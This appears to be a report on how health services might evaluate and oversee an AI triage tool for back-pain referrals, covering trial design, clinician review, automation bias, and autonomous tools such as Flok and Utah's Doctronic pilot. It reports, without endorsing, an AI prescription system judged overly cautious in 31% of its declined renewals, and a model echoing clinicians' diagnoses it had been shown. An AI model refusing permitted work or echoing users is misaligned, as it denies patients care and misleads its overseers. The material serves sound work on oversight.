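The referral tool's main expected benefit is saving the senior physiotherapist time, so the trial should test whether triage with the tool is not much worse than triage without it. This is called a non-inferiority trial. The researchers decide in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate, and the tool passes only if the data rule out a result worse than that.

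The main outcome would be late care, defined as a first appointment later than the patient's condition required. Two clinicians who don't know which arm the patient was in would judge this from hospital records and a telephone call 90 days after referral. They should not see the triage notes, because the tool might improve the notes without improving anything else. The trial would also record minutes spent per letter, false alarms and every dangerous diagnosis.

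**Comparison.** Half of the physiotherapists would triage with the tool and half as they do now. Randomising letters instead would require fewer letters, but a physiotherapist who sees the tool's proposals on some letters may read the others differently, as the fall in red signals in Kenya suggests. Such spillover makes the two arms look alike. This is more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, where it can help a bad tool pass, than in a trial looking for a benefit, where it hides some of the benefit. Physiotherapists who ignore the tool also make the arms look alike, so the researchers should also analyse separately those who used it as intended. Randomising within each service would prevent the imbalance between clinics that complicated the Kenyan result.

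**Sample size.** If patients were independent of one another, the number needed in each arm would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates of late care in the two arms, and d is the difference to detect or the margin to rule out. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives (2.5% in the direction that matters for non-inferiority), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of success if the assumptions are right. If 2% of patients get late care in both arms and the service would tolerate at most one extra late patient per 100, the formula gives about 3,070 letters in each arm, or 6,150 in total.

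One physiotherapist's patients are not independent, however, because a cautious physiotherapist makes cautious decisions about all of them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. To allow for it, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect, where m is the number of patients per clinician:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The Kenyan trial analysed about 91 patients per clinical officer. With the same number and an assumed ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The table applies it to three possible aims.

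| Aim | Letters if independent | Letters with design effect | Physiotherapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that late care falls from 2% to 1% | 4,600 | 8,800 | 97 |
| Rule out a rise of one point from 2% | 6,150 | 11,700 | 129 |
| Show that delays in dangerous conditions halve, from 7 to 3.5 per 10,000 letters | 134,000 | 255,000 | 2,800 |

The last row assumes that 0.7% of patients have a dangerous condition and that one in ten of those patients is delayed. At 300 letters a month, one service would need about 70 years to collect the required number of letters. No realistic trial can show directly that the tool prevents missed emergencies, so that evidence must come from the pooled test on known dangerous cases and from monitoring the tool after adoption.

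The ICC of 0.01 is a guess, and the required sample size is sensitive to it. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.006. At 0.05, the middle row would need about 34,000 letters. Records from the participating services could provide a better estimate before the trial begins. Collecting more letters from each physiotherapist has limited benefit. With 300 each, the middle row would still need 82 physiotherapists, and the number of letters would double to about 24,500.

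**Stopping rule.** In Kenya, an independent safety board reviewed the trial after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping it. Researchers had to report every serious event to the board within 48 hours. There was no rule for stopping early because of success. The back-pain trial could copy all of this and add two rules for harm:

- If a patient comes to serious harm after the tool proposed "routine" and the physiotherapist agreed, the affected service stops using the tool until the board has reviewed the case. The trial ends if the board finds a fault that is likely to recur.
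- Halfway through, the trial ends if the tool arm has about 30 more late patients than the other arm. With about 58 expected in each, a gap that large would be about two standard errors after allowing for clustering.

Time savings will appear within weeks, but they should not end the trial, because serious misses may take many months to emerge.

A single service has too few physiotherapists to run this trial alone, but it could join one or use the Nigerian design on a small scale. For each of 300 letters, the physiotherapist would record an urgency, see the tool's proposal and then keep or change the decision. A second clinician who had seen neither decision would telephone every patient, ideally the same day, and set the final urgency. The calls would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. This exercise would show how often the tool moved the physiotherapist towards the right answer and how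 often away from it, before any patient's appointment depended on the tool.

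## Designing clinician review that catches errors

A reviewer can correct a tool's proposal, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The outcome depends partly on how the service organises the review, and "a clinician checks it" can mean several different tasks.

To compare those jobs, suppose that 14 services like the back-pain service pool their triage in a regional hub that receives 200 letters a day. If the tool assigns the wrong urgency to 5% of the letters, it makes ten errors a day.

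### Four ways to supervise the tool

The times below assume that a physiotherapist needs three minutes to read a letter and decide.

| Arrangement | Time per day | Information the clinician needs | Authority the clinician needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every output | 10 hours | The full letter, and a way to reach the patient if it is unclear | To change any label without asking permission |
| Review only flagged letters | 1 hour for 20 letters | The full letter and the reason for the flag | To open unflagged letters and change the flagging rules |
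| Audit a sample | 1 hour for 20 letters | The letter, the tool's label and, later, the diagnosis | To suspend the tool and recall patients |
| Have the tool check the clinician | 10 hours, plus half an hour for 10 alerts | The full letter and the reason for the alert | To dismiss an alert after a second look |

A reviewer who must approve every output has a chance to stop each error before it affects a patient. Reviewing only flagged letters takes much less time, but it works poorly for triage if the tool chooses the flags. The letters that most need review are emergencies that the tool has labelled "routine", and the tool is unlikely to flag those. The flags should come from a separate check, such as a simple text search for "numb" and "bladder". A false alarm from such a search adds only three minutes of reading.

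Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, suggest further triggers for closer review: unsupported citations, answers that change between runs, and rare or atypical cases. Under their proposal, clinicians would still use their own judgement on every case.

An audit mainly protects later patients. If the hub audits 20 of its 200 letters, a missed emergency has a one in ten chance of being in the sample, and the patient may already have a routine appointment by the time anyone checks the letter. Audits are still useful for estimating how often the tool errs, and they take little effort.

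In the last arrangement, the physiotherapist triages every letter as now, and the tool raises an alert if it would have chosen a higher urgency. Penda Health's tool in Kenya worked in roughly this way. The hub should give the tool only the letter, not the physiotherapist's decision, because a model can echo what it has been told. In a sample of 58 cases from *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen them, compared with 3% when the model went first.

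Duke Health's *Comment* describes four conditions that van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set for useful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A hub can easily fail to meet the last two without noticing. A new graduate who has to email a manager before changing a label has little authority, and nobody can intervene if the booking system sends out appointments before the review.

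### What trained physicians did with planted errors

All of these arrangements depend on clinicians noticing when an output they review is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

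Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% among physicians given error-free model recommendations and 73.3% among those given recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top choice was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The errors probably reduced accuracy on the three affected cases by more than these averages suggest, because the averages also include the three cases with sound recommendations.

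The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, so it does not show that training is useless. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so a mix of good and bad advice might still have been better than none. Even so, a service cannot treat a training certificate as proof that its reviewers will catch errors.

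Experience doesn't remove the problem either. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

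A smaller study in the same review is a closer parallel to under-triage because it included cancers that the AI missed. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the missed cancers, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A "routine" label on a referral screen could similarly lead a physiotherapist to stop looking for the sentence about numbness.

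Both experiments included far more errors than a good product would make, and no patient's care depended on the answers. There is less evidence from live care, but it is somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no systematic difference. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the physicians caught the chatbot's errors, since their notes would look much the same if they had ignored it.

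The choice of reviewer also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed more often with wrong AI output, and in which people deferred more as the output became harder to verify. If a hub gave the review to its newest staff on the assumption that the tool had done the difficult part, it would be choosing the people most likely to accept the tool's mistakes.

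### A cue that improved scores

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-part cue meant to make physicians more selective. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians were randomly assigned to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without the cue. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors.

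The trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences explains how the researchers planned the cue:

1. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
2. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings.
3. A traffic light showed red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

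Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the three ratings are 90%, 70% and 65%. The average is 75%, which is below 80%, so the light is red and the physician knows to review this case more closely.

Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the interval includes very small benefits, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the traffic light.

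The cue may also work less well on natural errors. The researchers planted the errors in this study, so another model had a fair chance of noticing them. Natural errors come from the model itself, and models trained on similar text may share them. GPT-5.1 was also one of the three judges of ChatGPT-5.1's advice. Before using such a cue, the hub should test it on old emergency letters that the tool labelled "routine" and count how many get a green light, because a green light on a missed emergency could be worse than no light.

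### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Many products show their sources so that a clinician can check the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they first chose an answer alone, then saw the tool's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

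Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 right ones. Those totals hide two different behaviours, which the study measures separately:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the physician adopted the tool's answer, out of those where the physician was wrong at first and the tool was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the physician kept their own answer, out of those where the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong.

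An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both measures. A reviewer who always followed the tool would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

| Measure | A citation seemed to support the tool | No citation seemed to | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

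Physicians resisted wrong answers 92% of the time when no citation seemed to support them, but 34.8% of the time when one did. A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without supporting the claim beside it, and physicians often could not tell the difference. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the second row covers only 48 decisions and the researchers did not vary the citations at random.

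The 64.6% figure overstates how well physicians caught the tool's errors, because it leaves out cases where the physician's initial answer and the tool's answer were both wrong. The study's counts imply 44 such cases, and the physician did not reach the right answer in any of them. Physicians therefore ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions (34%) where the tool was wrong.

If the hub's reviewer catches 65% of the tool's ten errors a day, 3.5 get through, or about 875 in a year of 250 working days.

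| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors that get through each day |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 |
| 65% | 3.5 |
| 34% | 6.6 |

Most of these would be minor, but the table shows how much a service assumes when it says that a physiotherapist will catch the mistakes. A more accurate tool would also reduce the number missed. If the tool made half as many errors and the reviewer still caught 65% of them, 1.75 would get through. To match that through better review alone, the reviewer would have to catch 82.5%.

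A referral tool could cite its sources by quoting the letter. A reviewer can check "numb since Saturday" beside the label "emergency" in seconds. But no single line can show that a letter is routine, because a warning sign may appear elsewhere in it. An accurate quotation such as "pain easing with exercise" beside "routine" may stop the reviewer from reading on. The hub could ask the maker to show only quotations that support raising the urgency.

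### When the reviewer lowers the model's accuracy

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, as clinical officers in Kenya often did with red alerts. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported an early sign of this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

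Better models than GPT-4 have not removed the gap, and part of the problem was how physicians used GPT-4. Everett and colleagues reused the same cases but instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on the differences. Their 70 clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the model's analysis and 85% when they saw it first. The model alone did about as well as the assisted clinicians.

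Other results suggest that physicians using a model can do worse than the model alone. *RareLens* (2026), which tested a system for rare diseases, reports full success from start to finish in 21.3% of cases for the model alone, 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for unaided physicians. The model helped physicians considerably, but they still succeeded less than half as often as it did alone. In the dermatology study, the counts imply that the tool was right in 87.5% of decisions. Physicians using it were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer.

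A much larger set of experiments, in and outside medicine, gives consistent results. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 such experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Evidence on clinical work with language models is still sparse. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025 and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

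Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people at a task, a human who corrects it will probably make the results worse. They blame the loss of skill and people's distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among experts. They concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four have a financial stake. Neal Khosla runs an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

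A few bad corrections can cancel the good ones. The hub's tool labels 190 letters a day correctly and ten incorrectly. If the reviewer fixes 6.5 of the ten wrong labels but makes 6.5 of the 190 correct ones (3.4%) wrong, the number of errors stays the same.

For triage, however, the total number of errors is the wrong measure, because wrongly lowering a letter's urgency can do far more harm than wrongly raising it. Most of the experiments also gave everyone the same written case, so they could not measure what a physiotherapist learns by phoning the patient. The JAMA argument is therefore stronger for a reviewer who only rereads the letter than for one who can contact the patient.

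### Letters that mislead both the tool and the reviewer

Even a careful reviewer who only reads the tool's output will not catch an error they would also have made. Amoei and colleagues recommend measuring these shared errors before adoption with a "paired-error audit", in which clinicians judge a set of cases without the tool, the tool judges the same cases, and both sets of judgments are checked against an independent standard.

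In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. The example's 1.5% is 2.1 times that, so the clinician is a weaker check on the model than they would be if the errors were independent.

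The same numbers give an upper limit on how many model errors review can catch. The clinician would also have been wrong in 1.5 of every 7.5 model errors, or 20%, so a reviewer with no further information could catch at most 80%. In the dermatology study, the physicians were initially wrong in 44 of the 92 cases where the tool was wrong. They could therefore have caught at most 52% of the tool's errors, and they caught 34%.

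This overlap is likely in back-pain letters. A GP who writes "some altered sensation, ?longstanding" gives the physiotherapist and the tool the same poor information. The remedy is a telephone call or a referral form with a direct question about numbness.

The hub can run the audit on the old letters from its earlier test but should not expect a precise answer. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. Almost no service could meet a threshold that strict. Reading the shared errors one by one is more useful because it shows which kinds of letter need a call.

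### Loss of skill

A physiotherapist who always uses an AI tool to triage may become worse at spotting the tool's mistakes and at triaging without it. Sánchez's search found only one study with direct evidence of this, on colonoscopy at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In procedures without the AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

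The fall is large enough to worry about, but the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so differences in patients or season may explain some of it. Three months is too short to show whether a loss lasts, and reading an image during a procedure is quite different from reading a letter. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion article, suggests that overreliance may do the most harm early in a career, when doctors might never acquire the skill.

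The hub can guard against both risks by running one triage session in ten without the tool and having new staff learn in those sessions. It would lose little and gain an up-to-date measure of how well its physiotherapists triage on their own.

### The objection that oversight legitimises flawed tools

Some critics think requiring a human reviewer can do harm because it makes a poor tool look acceptable. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool marks it as probably cancer. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overriding it takes time and paperwork and leaves the doctor open to blame if the tool is right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limit of their time and attention.

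Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a Lancet viewpoint, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), that review under time pressure often becomes a cursory approval that reassures people without protecting patients. Writing from a legal perspective, Price (2026) points in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* to a growing body of research that finds clinicians poorly prepared for this review. Hospitals could test tools themselves, but many smaller ones lack the staff and expertise, according to Price as reported in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), so the work falls back on clinicians.

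The objection matters in practice in the US, where software can fall outside device regulation partly because a professional is able to review its reasoning. A product can therefore avoid a regulatory examination that might have exposed its faults, even if the professional does little actual reviewing.

One reply to the critics is that they describe bad oversight, and that services can provide better. The Duke commentary takes this view and sets out four conditions for services to build in from procurement onwards. Abulibdeh and colleagues also propose remedies, including community bodies with the power to suspend a harmful system. Neither approach works if the employer is counting on savings in the reviewer's time to pay for the tool.

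Oversight has worked where someone measured it. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that such tasks suit review because the AI points to a spot that a radiologist can inspect quickly. Checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This explanation is untested, but it fits the referral tool, because a physiotherapist who can check "emergency" from one line has to read everything to check "routine".

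The critics are right that a named reviewer is not evidence of safety, and the planted-error trials support them. Review still has some value, since the dermatologists rejected a third of the tool's wrong answers. A service should therefore use its measured catch rate to estimate how many errors will remain after review, and reject the tool if there are too many. A service that hasn't measured its catch rate should assume that the reviewer catches few errors.

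### A review design for the referral hub

For each letter, the review could run as follows:

1. The screen shows the GP's full letter, without the tool's label or a summary.
2. The physiotherapist records an urgency.
3. The screen then reveals the tool's label, which the tool has produced from the letter alone.
4. If the two differ, the more urgent label stands unless a second clinician or a call to the patient justifies lowering it.

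Recording one's own judgement first does not prevent deference to the tool. The dermatologists did so and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the tool was wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the model was right more often than the clinicians, so seeing its analysis first would tend to raise scores if it encouraged them to defer. The hub is mainly concerned with the occasional case where the tool is wrong.

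The last step makes the recorded judgement valuable, because a physiotherapist who wrote "emergency" cannot quietly change it to match the tool's "routine". A dangerous letter then gets through only if both the physiotherapist and the tool miss it, or if someone wrongly lowers the label afterwards. If the tool misses one emergency in ten, the physiotherapist misses one in 20 and their errors are independent, both will miss one in 200. If they miss the same emergencies twice as often as independence predicts, both will miss one in 100. Amoei and colleagues also want an independent second clinician to settle disagreements, so that neither party learns to give way. The hub should not set a target for agreement with the tool, because the physiotherapist and the tool can agree when both are wrong.

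Planted errors would show whether the review still works, whereas real ones are too rare to do so. If 0.7% of letters describe a dangerous condition and the tool misses a tenth of those, it misses one about every 1,430 letters, or every seven working days. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) notes that decades of research have found people to be unreliable supervisors of automation over long periods. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, likewise warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output.

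Each day, the hub could mix two altered old emergency letters into the review queue, each with a false "routine" label from the tool. The software would record whether the physiotherapist recognised the emergency unaided and whether they tried to lower its priority afterwards, then remove the letter before anyone made a booking. Staff should know that the tests exist, but not which letters they are. Testing a hundred letters would take ten weeks. If the reviewers caught 65, the true catch rate would probably lie between 55% and 74%. Managers should use the results to change the review, not to discipline individuals, or staff will protect themselves by marking everything as an emergency.

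Workload also needs a firm limit, because Hunton and colleagues list time pressure, lack of sleep and overload among the things that may stop clinicians from recognising a wrong answer. At three minutes a letter, a two-hour session covers 40 letters, and the hub would need five sessions a day. The 40-letter limit is a starting guess, and sessions are too long if reviewers catch fewer planted errors towards the end than at the start.

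All this takes at least the ten hours of reading a day that the hub would need without the tool, plus time for disagreements. The hub gains a second reader and a queue that puts the most likely emergencies at the top, so that a physiotherapist sees them within the hour. It does not save the time that the tool's maker probably promised. To save that time, the hub would have to let the tool settle some letters without a clinician reading them.

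## Deciding whether a tool may treat patients without a clinician

If the referral tool handled letters without a physiotherapist reading them, the hub would save up to ten hours of reading a day but miss more patients with dangerous conditions. The hub receives 200 letters a day, or about 50,000 a year, and about 350 of those patients (0.7%) have a dangerous condition. Under the review design above, the tool and the physiotherapist together would miss about one in 100 of them, or three or four patients a year. If the tool misses one in ten, it would miss 35 a year on its own.

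Before dropping the check, the hub therefore has to show either that the tool misses far fewer than one in ten, or that it will only settle letters where the check catches almost no mistakes. It also needs another way to find mistakes, because at present the reviewer finds them.

### How Flok Health treats back pain

In musculoskeletal care, a smartphone app from the British company Flok Health already treats NHS patients with back pain this way, from first assessment to discharge. NHS Lothian, the health board for the Edinburgh area, describes the steps. A GP refers patients, or they refer themselves. The app runs a video assessment to decide whether it can safely treat them, then accepts them, sends them to another service such as their GP or the NHS 111 telephone line, or passes them to a Flok clinician for a remote appointment. Most accepted patients start with six weekly video appointments,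 in which the app sets exercises, asks about symptoms and adjusts the treatment.

According to Digital Health's trade news report *AI physio clinic more than halves NHS back pain waiting list*, the app uses video footage of a human physiotherapist in a setting that feels like a video call. The physiotherapist does not take part live.

NHS Lothian, Digital Health and NHS Education for Scotland all describe Flok without saying that it uses a language model. The "AI" may be software that chooses the next video clip based on the patient's answers. This section therefore uses Flok as a comparison, not as an example of generative AI. Flok shows what autonomous back-pain care can look like, but a buyer cannot use its results to predict how a language model would perform in the same role.

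The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers in England, has registered Flok, so the company counts as a provider of treatment as well as a maker of software. The app also gained Class IIa approval under EU device rules in about September 2025, after its largest English pilot had ended. Class IIa is a level of risk, and what a product may do alone depends on its intended use. Digital Health's *AI physiotherapy clinic expands across 11 NHS regions* (2026) therefore overstates the approval when it says this means the app can make diagnostic decisions without human supervision. A buyer could also ask why an app that has to recognise cauda equina syndrome is in Class IIa, when EU guidance would probably put the referral tool in Class IIb.

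### What the Flok evaluations can show

In 2023, more than 1,000 NHS staff with back pain referred themselves to Flok's app in pilots at four organisations. In Lothian, the app accepted 92% of patients immediately and sent 5% to other services. The remaining 3% spoke to a Flok clinician, and one of them went on to urgent care. All the patients who answered a survey rated the app at least equal to a human physiotherapist, and 86% of participants said their symptoms had improved.

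NHS Lothian adds that "as far as Flok is aware", the trials missed no red flags. This is weak evidence, because the follow-up NHS Lothian describes covered the patients the app had sent elsewhere, while a missed emergency would be among the 92% the app accepted. Flok stayed in contact with those patients through the weekly appointments, but one who went to hospital might have just stopped opening the app. Even complete follow-up would have provided little evidence, because at a rate of 0.7%, only about seven of 1,000 patients would have a dangerous condition.

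The Cambridgeshire pilot was larger, with more than 2,500 patients using the app over 12 weeks between February and June 2025. The back-pain waiting list fell by 55% in that time, and waits for all musculoskeletal conditions fell from 18 weeks to just under ten. Mike Passfield, deputy director of the NHS trust that ran the pilot, said it had also freed clinicians for complex cases, though Digital Health does not report how many hours it freed.

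Digital Health describes no control group, and the same initiative included "superclinics" and community assessment days, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the app. Some of it probably was, since the waiting list for in-person appointments at Cambridge University Hospitals grew by more than 50% after the 2023 pilot ended. But a waiting list measures only access to care. It gets shorter when a patient leaves it for the app, even if their back then gets worse or is found to have a tumour.

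Flok's own data show an average gain of 6.16 points on the MSK-HQ, a questionnaire about musculoskeletal health. Digital Health describes a gain above five points as significant. Most back pain gets better with time, so without a comparison group the average gain cannot show how much the treatment helped.

The same outlet reported in February 2026 that Flok had expanded to 11 NHS areas with more than 2.4 million patients, presumably counting everyone who could use the app rather than only those it had treated. An expansion this large makes a proper safety study possible. At the 0.7% rate, about 43,000 treated patients would include 300 with a dangerous condition. The NHS could estimate the miss rate by searching hospital records for every patient the app accepted. Starting the app in different areas on randomly chosen dates would also provide the missing comparison.

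### Patients who consult a chatbot alone

Many people already get unsupervised advice from general chatbots. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main evidence on how well this works, a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Three models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received the full written case. When people described the problem in conversation, the rate was below 34.5%, and those people did no better than a control group without AI.

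The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are several generations old, and newer ones may generate better questions. Sivanathan and colleagues doubt that more medical knowledge would be enough. They argue that training teaches a model to continue from what the user has written, whereas safe triage depends on noticing what the patient has left out. In 1,000 simulated headache consultations that they cite, models identified that a decision was not yet possible in 5.2% of cases with a complete history, and in only 13.8% when the history was 20% complete. The same problem arises when a person with back pain doesn't mention numbness.

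A maker can partly fix this by having the software ask every patient the same set of red-flag questions. Harada (2026) notes in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* that some purpose-built symptom checkers have kept harmful under-triage low in studies of real patients.

Harada's own audit found the opposite in a general model, gpt-4o-mini. For each invented Japanese case, the model chose one of ten actions, from rest to calling an ambulance. In the cases with red flags, its main recommendation was too mild in 99.7% to 100% of outputs, depending on the settings. For a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement, it usually advised self-care.

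These figures do not give an error rate for chatbots in general. The model was small and old, the 1,422 urgent outputs came from only six scenarios, and no clinicians set the correct answers. The instructions told the model to behave as a layperson, so it may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do. The shoulder and elbow study by Gökmen and colleagues, which tested a newer model, is a better guide for musculoskeletal care, though it also used invented cases.

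Harada's audit is more useful for showing how to test a tool. Reducing the model's randomness made its answers to urgent cases much more consistent (agreement between runs rose from about 0.45 to above 0.9) but no safer. The model also often marked a case as needing immediate action while recommending self-care, so a tester who looked only for urgent language would have passed those answers.

### Automated prescription renewal in Utah

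The US has begun to move toward autonomy with repeat prescriptions. In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, so this case, unlike Flok, involves that technology.

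The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against a national database.
3. It asks about the drug's effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.
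4. It sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, or passes the case to a physician.

The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician.

The original list of 192 drugs includes many that musculoskeletal patients take, such as naproxen, alendronate for osteoporosis, and baclofen, a muscle relaxant listed for back pain. When a patient renews baclofen, new trouble passing urine could be a side effect of the drug or a sign of cauda equina syndrome, which is an emergency. The software therefore has to ask about this symptom and hand any patient who has it over to a clinician.

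Utah planned to reduce physician review in stages. Physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they went to the pharmacy, check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that physicians would check only 10% of cases in the second stage. By summer 2026 the pilot was still in its first stage, so it had produced no evidence of how the software performs alone.

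In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The published results also give a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, these figures will no longer describe the system in use.

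About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit.

The Doctronic agreement lists measures to track but sets no pass mark. A second Utah pilot, with Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would not meet either threshold. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agree with each other. If physicians often disagree among themselves,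 a 99% threshold may measure how readily reviewers approve renewals more than whether the renewals are safe.

The numbers are also small. Even if none of the 1,250 Legion requests involved a harmful error, the true rate of such errors could still be about one in 400. That rate might be acceptable for an antihistamine but would not be for a blood thinner.

### What the medical boards want

In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and called for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The two sides have since formed a joint working group. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah also has pilots involving two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and that two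 large health systems are taking part.

The dispute then became national. In May, the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026), which represents the bodies that license US doctors, set up a group to draft recommendations on AI, especially tools used with little or no physician supervision. In July, 11 organisations asked the federation, in a letter published by Public Citizen (2026), to press state boards to oppose AI prescription renewal pending a review of its legality and safety.

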